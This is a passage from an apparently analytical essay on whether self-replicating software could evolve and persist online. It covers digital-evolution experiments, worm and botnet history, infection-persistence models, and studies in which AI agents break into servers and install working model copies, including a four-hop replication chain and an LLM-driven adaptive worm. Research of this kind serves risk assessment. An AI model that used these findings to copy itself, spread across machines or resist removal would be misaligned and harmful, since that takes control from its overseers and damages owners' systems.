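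Some of the short programs were parasites, which had lost the instructions for copying and ran a neighbour's copying code instead. As the parasites multiplied, hosts became rare. Then hosts appeared whose code the parasites could not use, and these spread until the parasites had nearly died out. James Madison University's *Tierra*, a summary adapted from one of Ray's papers, also lists hyper-parasites, which exploited the parasites, and cheats, which exploited programs that cooperated. Ray had not written any of these behaviours into the ancestor.

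Tierra inspired Avida, which a group at the California Institute of Technology created in 1993. Most Avida experiments begin with an ancestor of 20 instructions that can only copy itself. The experimenters reward programs with extra processor time for doing logical operations on numbers, such as reporting whether exactly one of two inputs is true. The language's only built-in logical operation is a simple one called NAND, so programs have to evolve combinations of instructions to perform the others. Adami reports that programs of several hundred instructions readily evolve and can perform a good fraction of the 78 rewarded operations. Tierra's successful programs were mostly short, but Avida's grew because extra code could earn them extra processor time.

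In the best-known Avida experiment, published in 2003, the biologist Richard Lenski and colleagues tested how such abilities evolve. When simpler operations also earned rewards, 23 of 50 populations evolved a difficult operation called EQU, which checks whether two inputs match. When only EQU earned a reward, none of another 50 populations evolved it. Evolution reached EQU by building on simpler operations that were useful in themselves, rather than by finding the whole combination at once.

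Both systems show that programs can evolve by natural selection and acquire abilities that nobody wrote for them. They also depend heavily on people. Ray and the Avida group wrote the first programs and built computers that tolerated mutation, and the Avida group decided which abilities to reward.

### Tierra on the Internet

Ray (1995), in *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, planned to give Tierra more room by having thousands of volunteers run it in the background on computers connected to the Internet. Its programs would move between these computers. More processor time would be free at night, so Ray imagined programs migrating around the planet each day to stay in the dark. He hoped for something like the Cambrian explosion, after which people would collect useful programs from the reserve and breed them, as farmers had bred crops and livestock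 from wild species.

Ray planned to keep the programs on machines running the Tierra software, because nothing else could run them. A program could request a move to any network address, but the software changed the request to the nearest address of a participating machine, according to the *Network Tierra FAQ*. Sun Microsystems hired a security expert, Tsutomu Shimomura, to review the design. The project also depended on volunteers to host the programs, and Ray warned that those who got nothing out of it might stop running the software within weeks or months.

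*Network Tierra* describes tests on about 150 machines in Japan, the United States and Europe. Tierra stopped running on a machine for ten minutes whenever someone touched its keyboard or mouse. At random intervals an "apocalypse" killed every program on a machine, so a lineage that never moved to another machine was certain to die out. Ray gave the new ancestor ten "cells", parts of the program that ran at the same time. Two copied the program, and the other eight gathered information about other machines to help its offspring choose where to go.

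At first the programs evolved to be simpler, usually losing their sensing cells within a day and spreading at random. In late October 1997, Ray's team found bugs in the sensing code, so the cells had been using processor time without providing useful information. After the team fixed the bugs, the sensing cells persisted. Blakeslee's *Computer 'Life Form' Mutates in Evolution Experiment* reported three cases in which a program had duplicated a gene and the two copies had begun to diverge, which biologists consider an important source of complexity in living things. Ray's later *Evolution of Complexity* reported that the sensing cells had divided their work between two groups, raising the number of cell types from two to three.

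That is progress, and it shows that evolving programs can make use of differences between networked computers. But the result was far from a Cambrian explosion. The most recent release on *Welcome to the Tierra home page* is from March 2004. The test also provides little evidence about whether evolving programs could survive in the wild, because every machine they reached had an owner who had chosen to run Tierra.

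### Why digital evolution stalls

Ray writes in the same paper that, after a long period of adaptation, the original Tierra "inevitably enters a period of permanent evolutionary stasis". Taylor, Dorin and Korb noticed the same pattern in many other systems, and more recent work agrees. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) says that most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau in complexity. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes the population settling on one good solution and then producing little that is new.

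A system that stalls is not open-ended, though researchers have not fully agreed on what that term means, as *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes. It also notes that some of the measures in one toolbox make sense only in Avida. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) distinguishes variation, which produces new examples of a known kind, from innovation, which changes the description needed for the kind itself, and transformation, which changes the concepts used in such descriptions. A slightly shorter copying program in Tierra was a variation, while the first parasite was arguably an innovation. Stalled systems keep producing variations but few or no innovations.

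Ray's main explanation in 1995 was that Tierra selected too strongly for speed. A simple program of 20 to 60 bytes that copies itself quickly will outbreed a complex one that takes longer to copy, unless the complexity brings in more resources. Avida and the networked Tierra both support this explanation, since their programs gained or kept complex abilities when those abilities brought in more resources.

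More complex surroundings may not always prevent a stall. Ray pointed to tropical rainforests that grow on plain white sand. Their physical environment is simple, but each species has to adapt to hundreds of thousands of others, and these adaptations create new conditions for the rest. On this view, a digital world stalls when its programs stop creating new conditions for one another to adapt to. Avida is an extreme case because, according to Adami, its standard version involved virtually no adaptation of programs to one another.

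*How Turing parasites expand the computational landscape of digital life* (Seoane and Solé, 2019) tests this idea with a very simple model. Hosts earn rewards by predicting a string of ones and zeros, and parasites take some of those rewards by predicting their hosts. A host that uses a longer internal pattern is harder to predict, but the pattern takes more resources to maintain. The parasites drove the hosts to become more complex, then became more complex themselves. Under some conditions the whole population collapsed instead. The results support Ray's reply, but complexity in the model is measured only by the length of the pattern, so the model cannot show whether an arms race would produce new kinds of organism.

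Another possible cause is lack of space. The original Tierra held a few hundred programs, while a spoonful of soil can hold billions of bacteria. But the experiment in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) suggests that more space is not enough. It started with 524,288 random 32-byte programs for the Z80 processor, divided among 32 niches that each had a different formula to calculate. Programs that calculated their niche's formula correctly had more opportunities to interact with others, but they still had to evolve their own way of copying themselves.

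The first successful replicators used all 32 bytes for copying, and as they spread, the number of formulas solved fell. Later replicators used a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, which left room for other code, and the number of formulas solved then rose. When the researchers removed that instruction and similar ones, the population evolved a loop that copied one byte at a time. The method of reproduction therefore continued to evolve rather than simply stalling.

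The populations' success depended on contact between niches. When 5 per cent of interactions were with programs drawn from the whole population, solutions to easy formulas served as starting points for harder ones. When the niches were completely separate, no population got beyond the simplest formulas, such as 3*x* + 2. The researchers also gave each formula a separate population as large as all 32 niches combined. These populations solved at most 15 of the 32 formulas, and rewarding them for getting close to the right answer made no significant difference. As in Lenski's experiment, evolution needed a series of useful steps, which here came from programs in other niches.

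Even the connected population reached a limit, which Cicala and colleagues attribute partly to the programs' length and partly to their having no way to cooperate. The population also solved fewer of the harder formulas than a version in which the researchers had built in the copying, which left programs more room for other code.

Tim Taylor, in a separate 2015 review, and other researchers have proposed requirements for open-ended evolution. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes* summarises them as including a very large range of possible states, ecological interactions, and organisation at several levels, as when cells form bodies. The Internet would provide the first, and other programs and people could provide the second. People also keep writing new software, so the environment would not stay fixed as Tierra's did. An advocate could reasonably argue that evolution stalls only in small, closed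 worlds, but nobody has yet shown that a system meeting these requirements avoids the stall. Projects such as *TerraLingua* (2026) now look for open-ended behaviour in populations of language-model agents. The models already contain a great deal of human invention, so it would be hard to tell how much of any novelty came from evolution.

A less hopeful possibility is that computers are a poorer medium for evolution than chemistry. In *Selecting Naturally for Differentiation*, Ray considered both this and a lack of time and space as explanations for the difference from life on Earth, but said the reasons were uncertain.

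### Starting with a written replicator

The rarity of replicators in random code no longer matters if a person writes the first one. The SUBLEQ soups never produced a replicator on their own, but a hand-written one could take them over. The Internet is similar, in that people have written self-copying programs for decades.

The founder's descendants would still have to evolve, at least enough to keep up with defenders who can close a security hole on millions of machines in days. Once a hole was closed, a descendant would need a different one to get in, and code that was only halfway to exploiting it would produce no extra copies. Similarly, Lenski's populations never evolved EQU when the simpler steps towards it were not rewarded.

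Selection can also remove abilities before they become useful. Tierra's successful programs were mostly stripped down to what helped them copy quickly, and the first networked programs lost their sensing cells within a day because those cells brought no immediate benefit. If a programmer gave the first program in a population several methods of entering computers, mutants that kept only the method that currently worked might spread faster, and the whole population could then die out when defenders blocked that method.

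An AI agent that revises its own copies might avoid this problem, because it could plan several changes together and keep an ability it expected to need later. A founder that relied on random mutation could do neither, and its descendants would probably continue to live much as its author had designed until people found a way to stop them.

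## What the record of worms and botnets shows

People have been releasing self-spreading programs on the Internet, and others have been trying to remove them, since 1988. Premise 5 is that living software would survive such attempts and evolve. Worms and botnets provide evidence on both points, but most of them had operators who wanted to keep them running, and living software would have to survive without them.

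### Five outbreaks

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the first famous worm on 2 November 1988. It kept copying itself onto machines it had already infected, which slowed them so much that people noticed within hours. Researchers at several universities analyzed it and circulated fixes, and it was gone after a few days. The usual estimate that it infected 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the Internet at the time, is little more than a guess. Dibbell recalls that the antivirus pioneer John McAfee overestimated the damage tenfold.

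SQL Slammer infected about 75,000 servers in January 2003, most of them within ten minutes. It did nothing except spread, but its traffic clogged networks and put cash machines out of service. Slammer existed only in a computer's working memory, so restarting the computer removed it, but an unpatched server soon caught it again. Many owners had not installed the patch, which Microsoft had published six months earlier. The outbreak subsided once network companies blocked the traffic and owners installed the patch.

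The Conficker worm began spreading among Windows computers in November 2008. Microsoft had just released a patch for the flaw it used, but a third of machines still lacked it in January 2009. By that October, more than seven million systems were infected, according to Senki's *Conficker Working Group*. A coalition of companies and researchers took control of the web addresses that infected machines contacted for instructions. This cut off the worm's creators, who eventually abandoned it, but the worm remained on the machines.

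*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used nearly six years of records from those addresses to track Conficker infections. Infections peaked around the end of 2010, apparently because Conficker had run out of vulnerable machines, and then fell by 37 per cent a year in the median country. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. Countries with national programmes to help people clean their computers did no better than the rest. If the number kept falling by 37 per cent a year from one million in 2014, the last infection would disappear in about 2044.

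Mirai spread in 2016 among devices such as home routers and security cameras. *MoZombie* puts its size at around 200,000 to 300,000 devices. Its operators used them to flood targets with traffic, and one attack made Amazon, Reddit and Twitter unreachable for many users in the United States and Europe. Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* reports that Internet providers had great success by warning infected customers and limiting what they could reach online. Mirai's creators were later convicted in the United States, but they had already published the code, and other people have been releasing variants ever since.

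Kimwolf emerged in October 2025 from an older botnet called Aisuru. It mostly infects cheap Android television boxes, many of which have no security at all. According to Krebs on Security's *The Kimwolf Botnet is Stalking Your Local Network* (2026), it had more than two million devices by the start of 2026. After one attempt to shut down its control servers reduced it to almost nothing, it grew back to two million in a couple of days. In March 2026 authorities in three countries acted against Kimwolf and three other botnets, which together controlled more than three million devices. But a new version designed to withstand such seizures had been running since February. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* says it is unclear whether the original developers wrote it.

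| Program | Machines reached | Speed | What curbed it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm (1988) | Perhaps 6,000 | Hours | Fixes from university researchers | Nothing known |
| SQL Slammer (2003) | About 75,000 | Minutes | Blocked traffic, restarts and patches | Stray traffic, reported as late as 2016 |
| Conficker (2008) | More than 7 million | Months | Loss of its control addresses, then slow replacement of old computers | Infections on old computers |
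| Mirai (2016) | 200,000 to 300,000 | Days | Internet providers and prosecutions | Variants by other authors |
| Kimwolf (2025) | More than 2 million | Weeks at first, days after a takedown | Seized servers and an arrest, with partial success | A newer version |

The counts are rough. Asghari and colleagues point out that many providers regularly change their customers' Internet addresses, so one machine can appear in the records as several.

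Kimwolf's recovery is also weaker evidence for premise 5 than it looks, because its operators drove the spread, using commercial services that route traffic through people's homes. The recovery shows how quickly people can rebuild a botnet when millions of unprotected devices are within reach, but it is little evidence of whether the program could have recovered without its operators.

### When an infection persists

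Whether a worm lasts depends largely on how fast it spreads and how fast people remove it. The Internet has no immune system of its own, as Madhavapeddy and colleagues note, so removal mostly happens one machine at a time. Researchers often describe this balance with a model from the study of infectious disease.

Suppose that *N* machines are vulnerable and that *I* of them are infected. Each infected machine reaches *b* others a day, and owners clean a fraction *d* of the infected machines each day. Some of the machines the worm reaches already have it, so only a fraction 1 − *I*/*N* of its attempts lead to a new infection. The number of infected machines then changes at the rate

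dI/dt = *b*I(1 − I/N) − *d*I.

(The "d" in dI/dt is the ordinary symbol for a rate of change, not the removal rate *d*.) The number stops changing when new infections exactly replace the machines that owners clean, so that *b*(1 − *I*/*N*) = *d*. Rearranging this gives the share of machines that stay infected:

*I*/*N* = 1 − *d*/*b*.

The share is above zero only if *b* is greater than *d*. With *b* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.4 a day, it stays at 1 − 0.8, or 20 per cent of the machines, indefinitely. If owners raise *d* to 0.6, they clean machines faster than the worm can infect new ones, even when almost every machine is uninfected. The number of infected machines then falls by about 10 per cent a day or more, so 100,000 infections would disappear in about four months.

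A moderate clean-up can therefore achieve little. With *b* = 0.5, doubling *d* from 0.1 to 0.2 only lowers the infected share from 80 to 60 per cent, whereas raising *d* from 0.4 to 0.6 eliminates the worm.

In this model, a machine can catch the worm again as soon as its owner removes it, like a Slammer server that somebody restarted but didn't patch. A patch protects the machine permanently, so if every owner who removes the worm also installs the patch, the worm eventually runs out of machines to infect and dies out, however fast it spreads.

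It can then persist only if new vulnerable machines keep arriving. Suppose that a fraction *m* of all machines goes out of use each day and that new, unpatched ones take their place. The infected share settles at

*m* ÷ (*d* + *m*) × [1 − (*d* + *m*) ÷ *b*].

If *m* is one in a thousand, with *b* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.4 as before, this comes to about 0.05 per cent. About 5,000 of ten million machines would stay infected, compared with two million if nobody installed a patch.

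Manufacturers keep supplying such machines, and some supply machines that are already infected. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) describes a botnet of television boxes that left the factory with malicious software on them. Such a botnet grows as the manufacturer sells more boxes and doesn't need to copy itself.

The model also treats all machines alike, which makes extinction look easier than it is. Suppose that *b* is 0.5, and that owners clean nine-tenths of the machines at a rate of 0.65 a day but the neglected tenth at only 0.1. The average removal rate is about 0.6, which would eliminate the worm if it applied to every machine. But an infection lasts about a day and a half on a well-kept machine and ten days on a neglected one, or 2.4 days on average. At 0.5 new infections a day, each infection leads to about 1.2 more, so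 the worm persists.

Uneven connections have a similar effect on worms that spread along existing links, such as email contacts or shared folders. If every machine in one network has four links, while in another 99 of every 100 machines have three links and the other has 103, both networks average four links per machine. In the second network, though, the worm soon reaches the well-connected machine, because so many links lead to it, and can then reach about a hundred others. By the standard calculation, a worm could persist in the second network while spreading along each link about seven times more slowly than it would need to in the first. The physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani showed in 2001 that in very large networks with sufficiently uneven links, even a very slow spread can be enough for a worm to persist. However, cleaning the few best-connected machines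 in such networks does the worm disproportionate damage.

None of these models is suitable for forecasting the size of a real outbreak. Asghari and colleagues tried several on Conficker and abandoned them, partly because they assume constant rates, which is unrealistic over six years. In some countries, quite different parameter values also fitted the data equally well.

### Worms that nobody runs

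Living software would have to keep going without anyone's help, so the most relevant worms are those whose operators have left. The best example is Mozi, which appeared in 2019 and infects routers, video recorders and similar devices. Every infected device stores a copy of the program and passes it on, so Mozi needs no central server. In late 2023 either its creators or the Chinese authorities sent out an update that shut it down and replaced it on infected devices, and many people took this to be the end of Mozi.

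Mohammed and colleagues monitored the Mozi botnet for ten months in 2025 and still found an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day. Earlier studies had counted between 10,000 and 20,000. An infection lasted 49 hours on average, though half lasted less than about ten hours. To stay at that level, Mozi must make roughly 6,000 new infections a day, some of them probably reinfections. It is therefore quite close to the simple model in which nobody installs a patch, and its few long-lived infections resemble the neglected tenth of machines.

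New hosts also seem to help Mozi spread. In September 2025 the number of infected addresses at one Pakistani Internet provider jumped from 4 to about 1,000. Mozi had not changed, and the newest security flaw it uses dates from 2022. Mohammed and colleagues suspect that old devices had recently come online there.

The Mozi botnet copies itself, takes the computing it needs from its hosts, and keeps going even though nobody appears to be running it. It meets three of the four conditions for living software, but it does not evolve.

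Sality may become a second example. It dates from 2003 and spreads by attaching itself to other programs, so its infections renewed themselves without effort from its operator. According to CyberScoop, it infected more than 11 million devices in 23 years. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) describes how the company and police forces cut the operator off from the roughly 15,000 machines still infected in August 2026. They did not delete Sality from those machines, so it may now have to survive without an operator.

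Older worms survive in networks that are hard to clean. *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026), a post by an industrial security specialist, reports that it is not uncommon to find between 10 and 70 different worms in a factory's or utility's network, some of them more than a decade old. The infected computers are too old to run modern protection and too important to switch off.

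This is good evidence that a worm can outlast its maker's interest in it. It is weaker evidence that a worm could survive a determined effort to remove it, because hardly anybody has made such an effort against these survivors. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some Internet providers left Conficker alone because its makers could no longer control it, so it no longer seemed dangerous enough to justify the expense of removing it. A program that used a lot of its hosts' processor time would give their owners more reason to remove it, as the Morris worm did.

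### Why no worm is known to have evolved by itself

Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011) report in *Darwin Inside the Machines* that attackers created more than 700,000 new malicious programs in 2007. To the researchers' knowledge, people had designed all of them. Since then, no one seems to have found a clear case of a worm that keeps evolving without a programmer.

The oldest explanation is that ordinary code is brittle, meaning that most mutations break it. *Computational brittleness and the evolution of computer viruses* (1996) reports that people had already dismissed virus evolution for this reason. According to Iliopoulos and colleagues, between several per cent and tens of per cent of mutations leave a program working in digital worlds built for evolution, compared with a fraction of one per cent in the machine code of ordinary personal computers.

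Some viruses, however, have changed by accident and kept spreading. Chance damage to a virus called CIH produced a version that still spread but that most antivirus programs missed. A fault in Microsoft Word corrupted viruses written in its macro language, a simple language for automating tasks in documents, creating thousands of variants. Many still worked because their authors had programmed them to continue after an error. These variants arose at random, their copies inherited the changes, and some escaped detection as a result, so natural selection did occur briefly. But the known changes only hid the viruses and gave them no new abilities.

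The disguises that virus writers build into their code work only for a time. Iliopoulos and colleagues point out that once defenders learn to recognise a virus's behaviour, they can catch every copy, however different the copies look.

Another explanation is that programmers supply new variants so quickly that random mutation has little chance to contribute. When defenders attacked Kimwolf's control servers in December 2025, its developers responded by adding a new function, according to Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that several newer botnets spread by a method copied from Kimwolf and now compete with it for the same devices.

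Dibbell made this point in 1995, when he wrote that self-copying programs are "products not of nature but of culture". One of his examples is a New York virus writer known as Hellraiser, who found the Jerusalem virus on his own computer, studied it for weeks, replaced a few characters with Skism, his old graffiti name, and released the result. Antivirus researchers listed it as a new virus, Skism-1. Skism-1 was like a mutant offspring of Jerusalem, but the mutation came from a young man who wanted people around the world to see his name. He later decided that it was wrong to pollute other people's computers, and stopped.

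Such programs could still become independent, since people also bred the ancestors of feral pigeons. But Dibbell's point makes the speed at which malware changes poor evidence of what the programs could do alone. Sality's operator, for example, could not easily improve it, because a new version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files. Its copies communicated in the same way for twenty years, and CrowdStrike used weaknesses in that method to cut the operator off.

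Operators' motives may matter as well. Jon Clay of the security company Trend Micro told CyberScoop (2017) that people wrote Conficker when attackers mainly wanted notoriety, whereas most later malware exists to make money, although Asghari and colleagues report that one version of Conficker sold fake antivirus software for $50 to $100 a time. Criminals who make a living by selling access to a botnet need it to respond to commands, so a mutant that spread well but didn't respond would be worthless to them. The people behind Kimwolf and three similar botnets sold other criminals access to their devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026).

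That explains why few people have tried to build an evolving worm, but not why worms fail to evolve on their own. Mozi is useful here because it no longer seems to have authors or anyone trying to profit from it. If programmers and their motives were the only obstacle, Mozi should have started to change after 2023. Mohammed and colleagues found five versions in circulation and saw no new ones appear while they watched. One of the five became much more common from about August 2025, partly because it was the one spreading on the newly infected Pakistani networks. So Mozi has inherited differences, and some versions spread more than others at times, but it seems to have no source of new variation.

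The researchers told the versions apart by the pieces of text inside them, so they could have missed a small change elsewhere in the code, but they would probably have noticed a new way of breaking into devices.

Computers copy code so accurately that few mutations occur, and most of those break the program. Suppose that one copy in a million contains an undetected error, and that one in 200 of those errors leaves the program working. Mozi makes around 2.2 million copies a year, so it would produce a working mutant about once every 90 years. Both rates are invented, but the real ones would have to be far higher for mutation to keep up with defenders.

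Iliopoulos and colleagues were more optimistic about how long evolution would take. They cite an experiment in which bacteria took about 31,500 generations to evolve the ability to live on a new food, and estimate that computer viruses could go through as many generations within weeks. A worm like Slammer may reproduce that fast in its first minutes, when nearly every machine it reaches is still uninfected. In a stable population, each infection causes only one more on average, so a generation takes about as long as an infection lasts. Mozi infections lasted 49 hours on average, and at that rate 31,500 generations would take about 175 years.

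### Two readings of the record

In a discussion on his blog about whether AI could become feral, the philosopher Maarten Boudry calls viruses and worms "a decades-long natural experiment in self-propagating software". He argues that they have been loose since the 1980s, with billions of machines to attack, and have not come close to taking over the Internet. He expects any feral AI to face a similar struggle against an industry that keeps adapting to hunt it down, and he expects neither side to win for good.

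This is strong evidence against a takeover but weaker evidence against living software, which could inhabit the Internet without taking it over, as rats inhabit cities. If such software existed, we would expect something like a permanent struggle that neither side wins. Boudry also describes the viruses as "constantly mutating", but people wrote nearly all of the changes, so the experiment has mostly tested programs that could not adapt by themselves.

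Supporters of the inevitability argument can point out that even these programs were hard to eradicate. Conficker survived after its creators lost interest and despite an international campaign against it, and Mozi survived an update designed to remove it. On this reading, survival is the easier half of premise 5, and worms lacked adaptability. Michael Bailey, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech who co-wrote a major study of Mirai, told Engadget that Mirai could run on several kinds of chip, but that a person had to adapt it to each new kind. An AI model might do that work instead, though Bailey expects this to change the costs of attack and defence more than the kinds of attack possible.

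The believers' reading also leaves out most of the programs that people have released. Only a small fraction can still be spreading, and the survivors persist mainly on equipment that nobody maintains. Mozi's 12,500 devices are a tiny part of the Internet. Adaptability would help a worm enter new kinds of machine, which raises *b*, but it would not by itself stop owners from cleaning them. A program could hold machines that people look after only if it found new ways in about as fast as defenders closed the old ones. So far, every worm that has managed this for long has had programmers working on it.

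## AI models that copy themselves

AI models can now write programs, so a worm built around one might keep up with defenders without a human programmer. Somebody could release such a worm as the founder that premise 4 requires. To act as a founder, a model would have to get onto machines that nobody had prepared for it, install itself there, and leave copies that could do the same. Since 2025, several research groups have tested how much of this models can already do, but none of the main studies covers all of these steps, and in most of them a person told the model to make the copies.

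### From separate skills to complete copies

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a test suite for the skills a model would need to copy itself. The suite, RepliBench, which Black, Stickland and colleagues introduced in 2025, has 86 tasks in 20 groups, covering four abilities: obtaining money and computing power, getting a model's weights out of its developer's systems, installing a copy on new hardware, and keeping that copy running for a long time. The team tested five leading models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, although they succeeded at many of the component skills and were improving rapidly.

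*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the five models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. That score allowed ten attempts at each task. It is compatible with quite low reliability, because a model that succeeds only 7 per cent of the time has about a 52 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The tasks were also separate, whereas making a copy requires a sequence of steps. If there are ten steps and a model gets each one right nine times in ten, it completes all ten only about 35 per cent of the time.

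According to Air and colleagues, the institute's later results show its measure of self-replication ability rising from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. In the same evaluations, the institute saw no model try to copy itself spontaneously.

A group at Fudan University in Shanghai told AI systems to copy themselves completely and counted a success when a separate copy was running. In 2025 the group reported that 11 of the 32 systems it tested could do this without human help. One of them used Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and succeeded in 70 per cent of its attempts. But Air and colleagues point out that the group gave its agents direct access to the copy's destination. On the Internet, a program that needs a machine has to rent one or break into one.

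### Breaking in first

Air and colleagues at the non-profit Palisade Research added a break-in to the task. In May 2026 they published results from more than 1,000 runs in which they gave an agent a single instruction to break into a named server, find login details there, and install a complete working copy of a model and its harness. The agent got no further help, and a run counted as a success if the new copy answered a request.

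The open-weight models copied their own weights. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' weights secret, so the Claude and GPT agents copied the weights of an Alibaba model instead. Their results measure how well a model can install another model, and nobody has shown Claude copying itself in this way.

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Took full control of the server | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
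| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 of 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 of 43 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 of 40 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 47 of 124 | 30 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B (open-weight) | 31 of 31 | 25 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 48 of 59 | 28 | 16 (33%) |

The percentages leave out runs in which the model refused. Including them lowers the figure for Qwen3.5-122B from 19 to 7 per cent. But its refusals were inconsistent and depended on how the researchers worded the request, and anyone with a model's weights can train it not to refuse.

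The rise from 6 to 81 per cent came mostly from improvement in the steps after hacking. Claude Opus 4 took control of the server in every run, but then usually failed to transfer a very large file or to get the model working at the destination. Its successors completed these steps more often. OpenAI's models also improved, from no successes in 47 runs for GPT-5 to 12 in 36 for GPT-5.4, released seven months later.

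Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave a single prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on the first. The agent broke into the second machine and installed itself there. It also passed on the prompt, so the new copy attacked the third machine. The chain reached India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was still working when the researchers stopped it.

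That was one successful chain between prepared machines. A longer series of runs with Qwen3.5-122B gives a better idea of reliability. The researchers saved successful copies and made many further attempts from them, so one failure did not end the line. The success rate was 19 per cent for the first copy, 9 per cent for the second and 6 per cent for the third. If every agent had only one attempt, about one chain in a thousand would reach a third copy. The targets differed at each stage, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean the copies were getting worse.

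A population could still grow at such rates if each copy had enough chances. With a one-in-three success rate, each copy would need to find an average of just over three suitable targets before somebody removed it. Air and colleagues say that finding servers which are reachable, open to attack and equipped with suitable graphics processors (GPUs) is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. In these tests, the agent already knew the server's name. Each server had one simple security flaw, no protective software, and login details stored where an intruder could find them. It also had enough disk space and the powerful GPUs on which large models usually run.

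### A worm with its own supply of intelligence

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a worm built around an open-weight model that fits on one GPU. They set up a closed network of 33 servers, Windows computers and small connected devices, with weaknesses that are common in real company networks. They released the worm, left it alone for seven days, and repeated this 15 times.

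On average, the worm took full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62 per cent of the network. It produced about five generations of copies in a typical run and seven in the longest.

When the worm captured a machine with a GPU, it installed the model there. On weaker machines it installed only the harness, which sent its requests to one of the captured GPUs. This avoids the main weakness of a harness-only replicator, which is its dependence on a company's model. The worm also needs no income. But the copies on weaker machines still depend on the machines with GPUs, so if owners cleaned those machines first, the other copies would stop working.

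The worm in the study also read public security notices during the runs and used them to exploit three vulnerabilities that became known only in 2026, after its model's training had ended. Mozi apparently cannot keep finding new ways into computers like this. Guan and colleagues point out that a patch for the flaw used by the WannaCry worm had been available for months when WannaCry struck in 2017. A worm that acts within days of a public notice could therefore reach many machines before their owners protect them. It would still rely on other people to discover the flaws, and the flaws would not help it on machines that update themselves promptly.

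The word "adaptive" in the paper's title refers to how each agent responds to an unfamiliar machine, not to a population changing over generations. This ability could make evolution less necessary for survival, because a worm that can work out how to enter a new type of device doesn't need a chance mutation to do so.

People supplied much of this ability. The researchers' harness divided the work into stages, kept a memory of what the agent had learned, and gave the model technical guidance when it needed it. Guan and colleagues argue that small models did badly in earlier tests mainly because they lacked information, and that their reasoning was already good enough. The worm carries its harness with it when it spreads, so the copying is still real, but the worm is a founder that people designed, like the ancestor Tom Ray wrote for Tierra.

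The researchers built in limits on the worm's spread and deliberately left out anything that would hide it, whereas a criminal would do neither. But a worm that spreads for a week through a network full of known weaknesses provides little evidence about how long it would last once people were trying to remove it.

### Fifteen television boxes

Machines with powerful GPUs are a small part of the Internet, and their owners have good reason to watch them. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, therefore looked at cheap household devices, which often have poor security and receive little attention. Both work on an Anthropic team that looks for dangerous uses of AI. They tested the parts of self-replication separately.

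In one experiment, a single open-weight model, the 26-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 4, ran across 15 connected Android television boxes bought for about $55 each. Such a model calculates in a series of layers, and Infobae's *Gusanos de IA que viven en electrodomésticos* (2026) reports that each box held two. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, a token being a short piece of text, often less than a word. At that rate, a paragraph of 100 tokens would take more than four minutes.

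Another experiment tested whether a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion weights, could get a model running on nine unfamiliar types of hardware, from small hobbyist boards to Macs and one of Google's AI chips. It succeeded on eight. When each agent left notes for the next, the success rate rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to between 61 and 84 per cent in later ones, according to Infobae. Letting the small model ask a much stronger one for advice made no difference, because the small model didn't ask useful questions.

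The notes let an agent pass on what it learned during its own life, which ordinary worms can't do. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* (2026) compares this to the French naturalist Lamarck's theory that organisms could pass on traits they had acquired. The improvement didn't require some agents to die or to leave more copies than others, so it came from learning, not natural selection. The small model in Guan and colleagues' worm had also done better with more information, which suggests that a lineage could become more capable without any change to its weights.

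The last experiment tested the whole cycle of finding a device, getting in, starting a model and moving on to the next device. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes the network as eight simulated Android devices on rented cloud machines. The researchers had left the devices open, so getting in took no real hacking. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. None of the other open-weight models tested could complete the cycle without GLM-5.2's help.

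GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights and is far too large for such devices, so it ran on a separate server throughout. It installed Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on each device. The process therefore resembled a harness-only replicator more than a model copying itself. Switching off the server would have stopped the spread, because the small models could not have continued it.

According to Tom's Hardware, a very large model can manage the cycle from outside, and a small model can set itself up on many kinds of hardware, but nobody has shown a small model completing the whole cycle on cheap devices. Zhou and Freeman similarly say that models with up to 30 billion weights can do many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them. They expect that gap to close soon because small models have improved so quickly.

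### Why memory is a limit

To run at a useful speed, a model needs all its weights in memory. The space they take up depends on how many there are and how many bytes each one occupies:

memory in gigabytes ≈ billions of weights × bytes per weight.

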